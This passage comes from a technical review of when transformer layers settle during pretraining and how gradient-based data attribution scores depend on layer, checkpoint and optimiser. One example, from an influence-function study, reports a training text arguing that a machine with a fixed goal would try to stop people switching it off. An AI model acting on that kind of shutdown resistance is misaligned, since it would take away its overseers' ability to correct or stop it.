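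Finally, a layer could count as settled once its features are present, which researchers can read from a crosscoder's decoder norms. This can happen long before the layer's activations match their final versions, because a feature can still strengthen or rotate after it appears.

### Lower layers' activations converge first

*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for the hypothesis. It computes CKA for five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using what each attention and MLP component adds to the running vector rather than the vector itself. At every size, lower layers approached their final state sooner than upper layers.

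Model size mostly affected how far the upper layers lagged behind the lower ones. In the 2.8B model, nearly all layers resembled their final state within the first 20% of training, or about 29,000 steps. By then the average score was 0.8 for MLPs and 0.7 for attention, compared with about 0.5 in the 70M and 160M models. Most layers of the 160M model differed from their final state for most of training. So at step 30,000, the layers of a small model may vary widely in how close they are to their final state, while those of a larger model may be fairly similar. It is unclear whether the gap would keep shrinking in models much larger than 2.8B.

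Diehl Martinez and colleagues also looked for a property of the weights that goes along with early convergence. They used the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions along which a matrix acts with substantial strength:

$$\mathrm{ER}(\theta) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the matrix's $k$-th singular value, which measures its strength along its $k$-th direction. They divided the effective rank by the number of dimensions available, then checked whether layers with a high value also converged early. For attention, the correlation between these two yes-or-no properties fell from 1.00 in the 70M model to 0.73 in the 2.8B model. For MLPs, it fell from 0.63 to 0.11. The perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 70M model has only six layers. A low effective rank might slow convergence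 in the upper layers of small models, but it could equally be a result of whatever slows it.

In *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the stricter standard and also found that lower layers converged earlier. They trained models with an architecture similar to Llama and computed the cosine similarity between each layer's output during the first 10% of training and its output at the end. Since this order holds for two model families and two measures, it is probably not an artefact of CKA.

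However, any comparison of activations is biased towards this result. If an upper layer's weights reached their final values at step 10,000 while the lower layers were still changing, its activations would still differ from the final ones because its input would differ. Lower layers don't have this problem with the layers above them, since their activations don't depend on those layers' weights. To separate changes in an upper layer's weights from changes in its input, one could take the layer from step 10,000, give it the final model's lower-layer activations (rotated to match the directions it was trained on), and measure how close its output is to the final one. Without such a test, there is decent evidence that lower layers' activations reach their final form first, but only weak evidence that lower layers stop learning first.

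### Features present before training

The evidence from features seems at first to support the hypothesis that lower layers settle before upper layers. Ge and colleagues fitted a separate crosscoder with 24,576 features to each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, and plotted the decoder norms of 50 random features per layer. In the two lowest layers, most features existed from initialisation. In layer 6, most features formed from about step 1,000 onwards, and most of the other middle layers looked similar. With 50 features per layer, an estimated share of one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the plots can show large differences between layers but not small ones.

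The contrast is weak evidence about when layers learn. Random embeddings already distinguish tokens, so even a network never trained on text could have a feature for "century" in its lowest layer. Such a feature doesn't come from the training data, and its early appearance isn't evidence of early learning. The lowest layers also keep changing, as these features weaken during training.

A fairer test would leave out the initialisation features and compare when the emergent ones form in each layer. Under a strong version of the hypothesis, the turning point should come later in each successive layer. Ge and colleagues describe no such shift across the middle layers, but Pythia's checkpoints are so sparse around step 1,000 that a delay of a few hundred steps per layer could easily go unnoticed.

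Sawmya and colleagues found a pattern in Pythia-12B that does not fit the assumption that simple features belong to lower layers and complex ones to upper layers. That assumption may be another reason people find the hypothesis plausible, because it implies that a model that learns simple features first would finish its lower layers first. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations at selected layers and applied each one to all 36 layers. Features from layers 0 and 2 were very active near the bottom and faded through the middle, but partly reappeared near the output. Features from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly in neighbouring layers, while those from layer 30 stayed active across much of the upper part of the model. The activations fell into three groups by similarity: the first three layers, a long middle block, and the last layer.

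Sawmya and colleagues suggest that both ends of the model may represent details of particular tokens, which makes sense because the model takes in tokens at the bottom and predicts one at the top. If the model also learns token-level features first, the top layer could acquire some of its features as early as the bottom layers do. This is speculative because the comparison is between layers, not checkpoints. The fading could also be partly an artefact of allowing only one active feature per question, since a stronger direction could hide an early-layer feature that was still present in the middle of the model.

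### The output matrix and the attention below it

A strict bottom-up order would have the output matrix settle last, since it comes after every layer. This matrix has one row $w_v$ for each vocabulary token $v$, and the token's score is the dot product $\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$ of that row with the last layer's activation $h$. If primes mark the values at a later checkpoint, the change in the score is

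$$\ell_v' - \ell_v = (h' - h)\cdot w_v + h'\cdot (w_v' - w_v)$$

A better prediction can therefore come from a change in the layers, in the output matrix, or in both at once.

He et al. dated the changes in the matrix by combining six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, including how much the decoder norms changed and how far the feature directions rotated. In all three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the combined score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600, roughly the first 1% of training. The matrix's largest raw movement came slightly earlier, just before step 256 or 512. In OLMo-2-7B, the combined score peaked 1 to 3% of the way through the main training phase, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance ($p = 0.12$).

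By this time the rows contain information about words. He et al. trained classifiers to recognise 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of Pythia-160M's output matrix. The median accuracy rose from 0.50 (chance) before training to 0.87 at the end, and all 35 categories were recognisable by step 1,000. The top of the model therefore acquires much of its structure at about the time middle-layer features are only starting to form. This is hard to reconcile with a strict bottom-up order, although the matrix keeps changing afterwards.

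The output matrix also lags behind the layers for a short period. He and colleagues took Pythia-1B's activations from step 256 and decoded them with the output matrix from step 1,000. This lowered the loss by 1.50 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms) on Wikipedia text in nine languages. For activations from step 512, the same swap lowered it by only 0.15. The lag depends on how fast the matrix learns, so at least for this component, the timing is partly a consequence of a training setting. In models with 31 million parameters, He and colleagues set the matrix's learning rate to a quarter of its normal value, the normal value, or four times that. The median feature of the matrix peaked at steps 128, 64 and 32 respectively, while the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats.

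Theoretical work gives a reason to expect some learning to start at the top. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, studied a transformer with one attention layer that has to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol. It computes

$$f(w) = \sum_i \beta_i\,\gamma_i(w) - 1$$

where $\gamma_i(w)$ is the share of attention on symbol $i$ in the string $w$, and $\beta_i$ is that symbol's output weight. The attention shares depend on one trainable attention weight $\alpha_i$ per symbol. Differentiating gives

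$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i} = \gamma_i\Big(\beta_i - \sum_j \gamma_j \beta_j\Big)$$

If all the output weights are equal, the bracket is zero for every symbol and the attention weights get no gradient, because moving attention from one symbol to another doesn't change the output.

Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that this model can learn the task in three phases: one gradient step on the output weights, one on the attention weights, and then further training of the output weights. If the attention step comes first and attention starts uniform, the error stays above a fixed level for at least one target symbol. Ordinary training of both parts together followed a similar order. In an experiment with 50 symbols, the output weights started to separate first, and the attention weights began to favour the target only around step 31.

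The order may be much less strict in real language models. The three-phase plan matched ordinary training on five of six small tasks, but not on the one where the model had to detect two symbols together. That model had four heads, and training the attention alone reached 94% accuracy, slightly above the three-phase plan's 93% (ordinary training reached 99%). Han and Ghoshdastidar suspect that with several heads and random output weights, some heads favour a target symbol from the start, so their attention gets a useful gradient immediately. Pretrained language models have many more heads, but their early learning still looks somewhat similar, since Pythia learns token frequencies, which require no attention, before most of its middle-layer features form.

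### Training the layers in a different order

Several groups have changed the order in which layers learn and measured the effect on the finished model. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that upper layers normally settle into attention patterns too early, while the lower-layer features they attend to are still changing. They trained a 20-layer model with 270 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens. Early in training, they cut the learning rate of the queries and keys in the upper half of the layers to a quarter of its normal value. They restored the normal rate once heads in the lower half began attending to earlier occurrences of the current token, typically about 4% of the way through training.

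This reduced the final perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) from 26.80 to 26.30, averaged over three runs. The modified model also reached the ordinary model's final loss with 13% fewer tokens. In a 700-million-parameter model, the improvement was smaller but consistent, from 18.23 to 18.10. Halving the learning rate of every parameter raised perplexity to 31.42, so slower learning in general does not explain the gain. But Zhu and colleagues do not report slowing the queries and keys of the lower half instead, so it is uncertain how much the layers' position matters.

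Their measurements of the unmodified model are more informative about the natural order than the gain is. At 3% of training, attention in the model's upper half was already concentrated on few tokens, and the copying heads in its lower half had passed their threshold. The model also relied heavily on the upper half. Setting that half's queries and keys to zero, which makes its heads attend equally to all earlier tokens, raised perplexity by 82.3, compared with only 0.35 under the modified learning rate. One half may still have been slightly ahead within the first 3%, but the upper layers clearly began developing before the lower ones had finished.

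Whether this happens seems to depend on the architecture. In a model similar to Llama, slowing the upper queries and keys improved perplexity by only 0.02. Zhu and colleagues traced most of the difference to the MLP. In the GPT-style model it computes $W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\phi(W_{\mathrm{in}}x)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. A gated MLP, as in Llama, multiplies two signals:

$$W_{\mathrm{out}}\big[\psi(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}x\big]$$

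A gated MLP multiplies two signals. Early in training both are small, so their product is smaller still, and the MLP's unstable output adds less to the vectors that upper attention uses. At 3% of training, the upper MLPs' output was 55% smaller with one type of gate. Replacing only the MLP in the GPT-style model with this gated version cut the benefit of the slowdown from 0.59 to 0.11. Pythia's MLPs have no gate, so its upper attention may also specialise early, and the order in which its layers settle may be a poor guide to the order in newer models.

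Chen and colleagues instead controlled how much each layer contributes. Their method, Progressive Residual Warmup, multiplies what layer $l$ adds to the running vector at step $t$ by

$$\alpha(l,t) = \min\left(\frac{t}{T\,l},\,1\right)$$

With $T = 1{,}000$, the first layer reaches full strength at step 1,000 and the twenty-fourth at step 24,000. This schedule lowered perplexity in standard models trained on 50 billion tokens, from 14.67 to 14.30 at 130 million parameters and from 10.32 to 9.86 at 1.3 billion.

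They also tried other orders in a 24-layer model with 350 million parameters. Without any warmup of this kind, its perplexity was 15.21. The columns show when the last layer reached full strength:

| Order | Step 1,000 | Step 12,000 | Step 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower layers first | 14.60 | 14.41 | 14.43 |
| All layers together | 14.79 | 15.06 | 15.29 |
| Upper layers first | 14.98 | 15.57 | 15.65 |

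Warming up the lower layers first works best in every column, and its advantage grows with a longer warmup. But a short warmup improved on 15.21 even when the upper layers came first, so part of the benefit must come from starting gradually. In a variant with additional normalisation, however, the short upper-first warmup was slightly worse than none. A strict sequence, in which each layer added nothing until the one below had reached full strength, was much worse than all of these, with a perplexity of 19.51. The model seems to benefit when lower layers have a head start but upper layers begin learning before the lower ones reach full strength.

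The gain from Progressive Residual Warmup probably also has a different cause from the one Zhu and colleagues describe. Chen and colleagues used gated MLPs, and slowing the upper queries and keys hardly helps in models that have them. One possible cause is the warmup's effect on the size of the activations. In ordinary training, activation size soon began to grow exponentially from layer to layer, while with the warmup it grew more gently and closer to linearly.

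Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Late-to-Early Training*, changed what the lower layers learn. While training a large model, they ran a small pretrained model on the same text and rewarded the large model for making an early layer's activations similar to the small model's last-layer activations. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{prediction}} - \lambda(t)\,\cos\big(h_{\mathrm{early}},\,h_{\mathrm{small}}\big)$$

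where $\lambda(t)$ started at 0.1 and fell linearly to zero. With a small model of about a tenth the size, average accuracy on nine tasks rose from 41.6% to 43.6% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model. After only 67% of the training steps it was already 42.5%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 45.5%. Zhao and colleagues also tried aligning a middle or last layer of the large model, and taking the target from a middle layer of the small one. Matching the small model's last layer to an early layer of the large one worked best. When they aligned the large model's middle or last layer instead, perplexity rose after the alignment ended.

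This suggests that lower layers can learn, early in training, to represent what another model computes only in its top layers. If lower layers normally acquire simple features first, a lack of capacity is probably not the whole reason. The experiment does not show what those layers would learn without help, because the extra signal comes from a fully trained model.

If forcing lower layers to settle first improves training, that is generally weak evidence about the order in which layers settle in ordinary training. It could help by reducing interference between layers that already settle in that order, or by imposing an order that ordinary training lacks. Unmodified models provide better evidence. Their lower layers' activations converge sooner, but their upper layers start learning within the first few percent of training and can already matter greatly for predictions by then. Researchers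 therefore can't assume that an early checkpoint is informative only about the lower layers.

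## What a gradient at one layer and one checkpoint measures

Attribution scores compare the gradients of two texts. Both gradients depend on the whole model at the chosen checkpoint, so a layer's scores can keep changing long after its own activations have settled.

### The effect of one training step

Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ takes one step of plain gradient descent on a training text $z$. The step changes the parameters by $-\eta g_z$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$. If the step is small, the loss on the query text $q$ changes by roughly its own gradient $g_q$ times the change in the parameters:

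$$\mathcal{L}_q(\theta - \eta g_z) - \mathcal{L}_q(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_q\cdot g_z$$

The basic influence score is the resulting drop in loss, $\eta\, g_q\cdot g_z$. It is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a step on the training text also improves the prediction of the query text. A negative score means the step would make that prediction worse. In a batch of $b$ texts, each text's gradient is weighted by $1/b$, so its score shrinks by the same factor.

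This approximation treats $g_q$ as constant during the step, which is usually accurate enough. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss across all training steps of a small handwritten-digit classifier. For GPT-2, *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) found errors generally below 10%. The choice of checkpoint, later training and the training algorithm cause larger errors.

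### TracIn and influence functions

TracIn, the method that Garima and colleagues introduced, adds up a text's scores over all the steps that used it. Researchers rarely have the parameters from every step, so the practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\; g_z(\theta_i)\cdot g_q(\theta_i)$$

The formula assumes that the model trains on every text once between neighbouring checkpoints. This is realistic for a classifier that goes through a small dataset hundreds of times, but in pretraining a model usually trains on each text only once. At most one term of the sum then approximates the effect of an actual training step. The other terms estimate what the model would have learned if it had trained on the text at those checkpoints. Garima and colleagues accept this reading, which also makes it possible to score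 texts that were never in the training data. But a neighbouring checkpoint (step 50,000 or 51,000) is a better guide than the sum to what Pythia learned from a text at step 50,400.

Even the nearest checkpoint only approximates the model as it was when it trained on the text. Garima and colleagues use the first checkpoint after the text, while Nishida and colleagues use the last one before it. The difference probably matters most around step 1,000 in Pythia, when many middle-layer features begin to form between one checkpoint and the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, also lists the reliance on selected checkpoints as a source of error.

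Summing over checkpoints can also hide differences between them. When Garima and colleagues used TracIn to look for mislabelled photographs, they found more deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more trucks with the 150th. They think the model learned to recognise these classes at different times.

Influence functions start from a different question: how would the trained model change if $z$ had slightly more weight in the training data? Let $J$ be the average training loss and assume that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient of $J$ is zero. Adding $\varepsilon\mathcal{L}_z$ to $J$ moves the minimum by some small amount $\Delta$. At the new minimum the total gradient must be zero again, so $H\Delta + \varepsilon g_z \approx 0$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. Solving for $\Delta$ and multiplying by $g_q$ gives the change in the query loss:

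$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g_z, \qquad g_q\cdot\Delta \approx -\varepsilon\; g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

The influence score, $g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$, inserts the inverse Hessian into TracIn's dot product. This shrinks the gradient's components along directions in which the training loss curves steeply. Even a small move in such a direction would worsen the predictions of other texts, so one extra text can't shift the minimum far that way.

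Pretraining stops well before it reaches a minimum. $H$ may then have negative curvature in some directions, or none at all, and the formula loses its meaning. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used models with up to 52 billion parameters and replaced $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. Here $G$ is an approximation of the Hessian that never has negative curvature, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the positive number $\lambda$ keeps the inverse finite. If $\lambda$ is large compared with $G$, the score is simply the dot product divided by $\lambda$. (The Bayesian influence function avoids the inverse by measuring how the losses on two texts vary together across slightly perturbed copies of the model.)

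Grosse and colleagues warn that their influence scores describe only small changes around the final parameters, and they expect the scores to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. This seriously limits the scores' use for studying when features form. An influence function computed at the last checkpoint could identify texts that would slightly strengthen an induction head, but there is no reason to expect it to identify the texts that caused the head to form.

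### The split by layer

A dot product is a sum over parameters, so one can group its terms by layer:

$$g_q\cdot g_z = \sum_{\ell} g_q^{(\ell)}\cdot g_z^{(\ell)}$$

The term for layer $\ell$, times the learning rate, is the predicted drop in query loss if the step changed only that layer. This split is exact for TracIn at one checkpoint but not for influence functions, because $H^{-1}$ mixes gradients from different layers. Grosse and colleagues get a split by assuming that the layers are independent, which means setting the entries of $G$ that link different layers to zero. Their layer scores depend partly on this assumption.

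Adding up the layers' scores also misses the effect of changing several layers together. Suppose a prediction depends on the product $uv$, where $u$ is a parameter in a lower layer and $v$ is one in an upper layer. Each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter. If $u$ and $v$ are both zero, both gradients are zero, even if increasing both parameters would improve the prediction. Similarly, a previous-token head and the induction head that depends on it are probably of little use for copying without each other early in training, so first-order scores could understate how much a text helps to build the pair.

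### Activation similarity times error similarity

Most of a layer's parameters belong to weight matrices. For one token, a weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $a$ into an output $y = Wa$. The error signal $d$ at this output is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. A small increase in the entry $W_{ij}$ changes $y_i$ by $a_j$ times that increase, which changes the loss by about $d_i a_j$ times the increase. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore the outer product $d\,a^{\top}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $d_i a_j$.

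For a second token with input $a'$ and error signal $d'$, the dot product of the two gradients is

$$\sum_{i,j} (d_i a_j)(d'_i a'_j) = \Big(\sum_j a_j a'_j\Big)\Big(\sum_i d_i d'_i\Big) = (a\cdot a')(d\cdot d')$$

Garima and colleagues use this identity to save computation. For a matrix with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, it replaces a dot product over 16.8 million numbers with two much shorter ones. The identity also shows what the score measures. The factor $a\cdot a'$ is large when the model represents the two tokens similarly at this point, and $d\cdot d'$ is large when both predictions would improve from similar changes to the matrix's output. If either factor is zero, the score for this matrix is zero. The score is negative when the tokens have similar activations but opposite error signals, as when the same context continues with different words.

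Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2021) derive an equivalent result for fully connected networks in *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*. They write the gradient similarity at each layer as the product of a forward part, which depends only on the layers up to that point, and a backward part, which depends mainly on the later layers. The backward part also depends partly on the earlier layers, because their activations affect how the later layers respond.

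The error signal starts at the output, with one entry for each vocabulary token. Each entry is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if that token came next. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, that token's entry is −0.1; at 0.99, it is −0.01. Backpropagation computes the error signals of all the layers below from these entries, so when the entries shrink and the rest of the model stays much the same, every layer's error signal shrinks too.

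A text's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. The score for two whole texts therefore adds up every pairing of a token $t$ in one text with a token $s$ in the other:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s} (a_t\cdot a'_s)(d_t\cdot d'_s)$$

A 100-token query text and a 2,048-token training text give 204,800 token pairings for each matrix. The largest terms do not necessarily identify the words that mattered, because, as Grosse and colleagues point out, a token's activation includes information from earlier tokens and its error signal includes information from later ones. The score for predicting a word also falls on the token before it. For a query about the first president of the United States, much of the score of a text containing "President George Washington" falls on "President", where the model predicts "George".

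### A constructed example

An invented example shows how the two factors interact. Suppose the query text is about rivers and contains the word "bank". Training text A also contains "bank" but is about loans, while training text B is about rivers but uses "shore" instead. Suppose also that each activation has a token part and a concept part at right angles. A matches the query exactly in the token part and not at all in the concept part, and B does the reverse.

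Early in training, the layer represents only tokens, so the token part has a weight of 1, the concept part has a weight of 0, and $a\cdot a'$ is 1 for A and 0 for B. Later, the token weight is 0.3 and the concept weight is 0.95. Each weight enters the dot product twice, once for each text, so $a\cdot a'$ is $0.3^2 = 0.09$ for A and $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$ for B. The error similarity is 0.5 for both texts at both times. In the last row, the activations stay the same but all the error signals fall to a tenth of their size, as they might when the probability of the correct word rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

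| State of the model | $a\cdot a'$ for A | $a\cdot a'$ for B | $d\cdot d'$ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only tokens represented | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Concept represented | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| Concept represented, errors small | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 |

The ranking flips between the first two rows, although the texts and the error similarity stay the same. In the last row, B's score falls a hundredfold because the error signals for both the query and B shrank, while the layer represents the concept as fully as before. If only the query's error signal had shrunk, every training text's score would have fallen tenfold, leaving the ranking unchanged. B's score would have fallen to the level of A's if only B's error signal had shrunk. So among texts equally relevant to a query, those the model already predicts well get lower scores.

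Real activations do not divide this neatly into tokens and concepts, and a real model's error signals would change along with its activations.

### What high and low scores mean

A score is a poor guide to what the model already knows, because a text that helped build a feature may score near zero once the model has learned all it can from that text. Garima and colleagues found that gradients in their digit classifier were very small at late checkpoints. Scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint did.

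Language models, by contrast, keep making errors however much they learn, because the next word often remains uncertain. Suppose "The weather today is" continues with "sunny" in 60% of texts and "rainy" in 40%, and a model gives exactly these probabilities. It has nothing left to learn here, but the error signals at the output are still large. For a query that ends in "rainy", $d\cdot d'$ is 0.72 for each "rainy" text and −0.48 for each "sunny" one, which averages to zero over all the texts ($0.4\times0.72 - 0.6\times0.48 = 0$). Each training step would therefore move the model, and later steps would move it back. A high score for one text shows that training on it would help with the query at that moment, but the model may make no lasting progress.

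*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of cancellation in a small classifier of news articles. The classifier's bias parameters (constants added to a layer's output) had slightly larger gradients in total than its weights, but the biases moved only about a sixth as far during training.

A feature can't link texts before it forms. In the first row of the example, B scores 0 even though it is about the same thing as the query. The score is correct in a narrow sense, since a step on B would not yet improve the query's prediction through this matrix. But B might still help the model develop the concept, perhaps through other layers or through words it shares with other river texts. In the middle layers of Pythia, attributions from before about step 1,000 are therefore likely to miss most links based on concepts. The last checkpoint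 may also be a poor choice if the errors have become small by then. The best checkpoint for tracing a concept is probably one where the feature exists but the model still makes mistakes that the feature could help fix.

A lower layer's scores can keep changing after the layer has settled by the CKA measure. When its CKA is close to 1, the factor $a\cdot a'$ has roughly its final pattern, but $d\cdot d'$ can still change as the upper layers learn. (CKA does not correspond exactly to $a\cdot a'$, partly because Diehl Martinez and colleagues did not apply it to the inputs of the matrices.) The layer's ranking of training texts can therefore be quite different at step 30,000 and step 100,000, even if its activations hardly change in between.

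For the same reason, lower-layer scores can reflect high-level features. Yeh and colleagues found this even in the embedding table, where $a\cdot a'$ is 1 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones. Feature rotation is less of a problem for attribution than for dictionaries fitted only to the last checkpoint, because $a\cdot a'$, like CKA, doesn't change when all the activations rotate together.

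### Adam, learning rates and gradient size

Language models rarely train with plain gradient descent. Adam changes each parameter by $-\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where $m$ is a running average of that parameter's gradients, $v$ is a running average of their squares and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Parameters whose gradients have recently been large take smaller steps for a gradient of a given size. If one treats $v$ as fixed, the score for two tokens becomes

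$$\sum_{i,j} \frac{(d_i a_j)(d'_i a'_j)}{\sqrt{v_{ij}}+\epsilon}$$

The score no longer separates into two factors unless the denominator does, which is unlikely. Two tokens whose activations are at right angles can now have a nonzero score. The split by layer still works, and $a$ and $d$ still determine the score, but "activation similarity times error similarity" describes it only roughly.

The error can be large. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed individual texts from one training step, repeated the rest of the training, and measured the effect on the final loss. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Predictions from the formula for plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.48 with the measured effects, depending on the learning rate. Predictions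 from a formula that accounts for AdamW reached 0.73 to 0.84.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, found a smaller gap for the immediate effect of a single step, with a correlation of 0.84 for the plain formula and 0.999 for their Adam version. They also report a correlation of only 0.11, but this compares scores from separate runs with the two algorithms, so it partly reflects differences between the resulting models. In another test, they paraphrased a training text and looked for the original among about 1,000 candidates. The plain formula ranked the original 150th on average, and the Adam version ranked it about 7th. The plain formula did no better (166th) when the query repeated part of the original word for word, so its failure here was not specific to links of meaning. *OptiSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, also cites evidence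 that uncorrected scores favour long texts with large gradients.

Correcting for Adam after the fact is often impossible. According to the documentation of *dattri-LLM* (2026), an attribution library, the correction needs Adam's running averages from the step that used the text. Checkpoints don't always include these averages. The checkpoints in *GRASP* (2026), a study of pretraining attribution, lacked them, so the comparison had to use a simplified version of an established Adam-based method.

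The learning rate matters in two ways. It multiplies the score directly, so early in Pythia's warm-up even very useful texts get low scores unless one leaves $\eta$ out. It also affects how well a score predicts a text's effect on the finished model. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate that removing $z$ from step $t$ would raise the final query loss by

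$$\eta_t\; g_q(\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Big]\, g_z(\theta_t)$$

where $T$ is the last step and each factor in the product describes how one later step alters what the model learned from $z$. The formula combines a gradient from step $t$ with one from the end of training. A rotation of features between the two could therefore weaken a text's influence, which can't happen when both gradients come from one checkpoint.

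Small errors in each factor accumulate, and they grow with the learning rate. With the correct AdamW formula, the rank correlation that Deng and colleagues measured for a small digit classifier fell from 0.79 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ to 0.21 at $10^{-3}$. It was also lower for examples from earlier steps, which are followed by more training. Pretraining typically uses peak learning rates of $10^{-4}$ or more and runs for many steps. Scores from an early checkpoint may therefore show reasonably well what the model was learning at that time while poorly predicting what it retained by the end of training.

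Finally, layers differ in the size of their gradients. Before each activation enters attention or the MLP, Pythia's layer normalisation rescales it to a standard length, then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. For the matrices that take this vector as input, $a\cdot a'$ behaves much like a cosine similarity, so layers with longer activations do not automatically get higher scores. But during backpropagation, normalisation also divides the error signal by the activation's original length. Since activations usually get longer from layer to layer, this is one reason gradients can be larger in lower layers.

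*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that in a small transformer trained on sorting, the gradient size was 0.172 in layer 1 and 0.052 in layer 3, a ratio of 3.3. A score multiplies two gradients, so if both texts had this ratio, the same cosine similarity would count about 11 times as much in layer 1 as in layer 3. But many attention heads in layer 1 had large gradients and little effect on the model's answers, while many in layer 3 had small gradients and a large effect.

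A total over all layers can therefore mostly reflect the few layers with the largest gradients. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) describes this problem and notes that positive scores in some layers can cancel negative ones in others. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives each group of parameters its own weight $w_j$, making the score $\sum_j w_j\, g_q^{(j)}\cdot g_z^{(j)}$, and learns the weights from the rankings that an existing method produces. A simpler remedy is to divide each layer's gradients by their length. In the constructed example, B's score would then stay the same as the errors shrank, so it would no longer show how much the model still had to learn.

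## How the choice of layer changes which data looks influential

Researchers rarely score training texts with all of a model's parameters, because the gradients take up too much space. In *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate that the gradients of 10,000 texts would fill about 140 terabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. Many studies therefore use only the last layer, while others use the word embeddings, the MLPs or a few middle layers.

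The choice of layer can change which training texts rank as most influential, as well as how much computation the ranking takes. Vitel and Chhabra correlated the scores that different layers gave to the same texts. Layers close together agreed, while early, middle and late layers agreed only weakly with one another.

### Influence by depth in a 52-billion-parameter model

The best-known results on pretrained language models come from Grosse and colleagues, who computed influence functions for the MLP parameters of a 52-billion-parameter model at its last checkpoint. For each of 50 randomly chosen queries, they took the 500 training sequences with the highest scores and divided each score among nine blocks of layers. Averaged over all queries and sequences, the blocks contributed about equally.

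Individual queries looked very different from this average. When the model completed a famous quotation or a simple fact, the influence was mostly in the upper layers. For a maths word problem, a binary search program and a translation from English to Mandarin, it was mostly in the middle layers. For role-play queries, it was also mostly in the middle, with some in the bottom and top layers. The patterns were roughly the same in a model with 810 million parameters, but less consistent.

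The choice of layers also changed which texts came out on top. In one query, the model had to complete "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". Grosse and colleagues ranked the training sequences three times, using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers:

| Layers used | Top sequence | Contains "consumer price index" |
|---|---|---|
| Lower third | a report on US inflation figures for July 2018 | yes |
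| Middle third | a list of economic indicators, such as the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence | no |
| Upper third | an explanation of how India measures retail inflation | yes |

The same pattern appeared for a role-playing query about a superintelligent AI. The most influential sequence for the upper third of layers was about companies that learn quickly, and its link to the query was the phrase "to survive and thrive". The most influential sequence for the middle third argued that a machine with a fixed goal would try to stop people from switching it off.

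The two factors in a gradient score, activation similarity and error similarity, may explain why scores from both the lower and upper layers favour texts that share words. In the lower layers, activations still depend heavily on the input tokens. In the upper layers, the error signal has passed back through only a few layers from the output, where it has one entry per vocabulary token, so two texts tend to have similar error signals if they continue with the same words. In the middle layers, both factors can reflect something more general. This explanation is plausible, but Grosse and colleagues did not test it.

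The evidence for the middle layers is also limited. Grosse and colleagues report that the middle layers generally gave the most abstract matches, but they illustrate this with only these two queries, and abstractness is a matter of judgement. To save computation, they re-ranked only the 10,000 sequences with the highest total scores, so they could easily have excluded a sequence that only the middle layers connect to the query. And since the influence for the inflation query was concentrated in the upper layers, the list of economic indicators probably influenced this prediction less than the texts that contain the answer. The middle layers may be the best place to look for thematically related texts even if most of the influence is in other layers.

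### Cancellation and the case for word embeddings

Yeh and colleagues recommend the opposite end of the model from the last layer that most studies used, namely the word embeddings. Their argument is that cancellation, in which texts have large gradients that mostly undo one another, is worse in later layers. They measure it with the cancellation ratio

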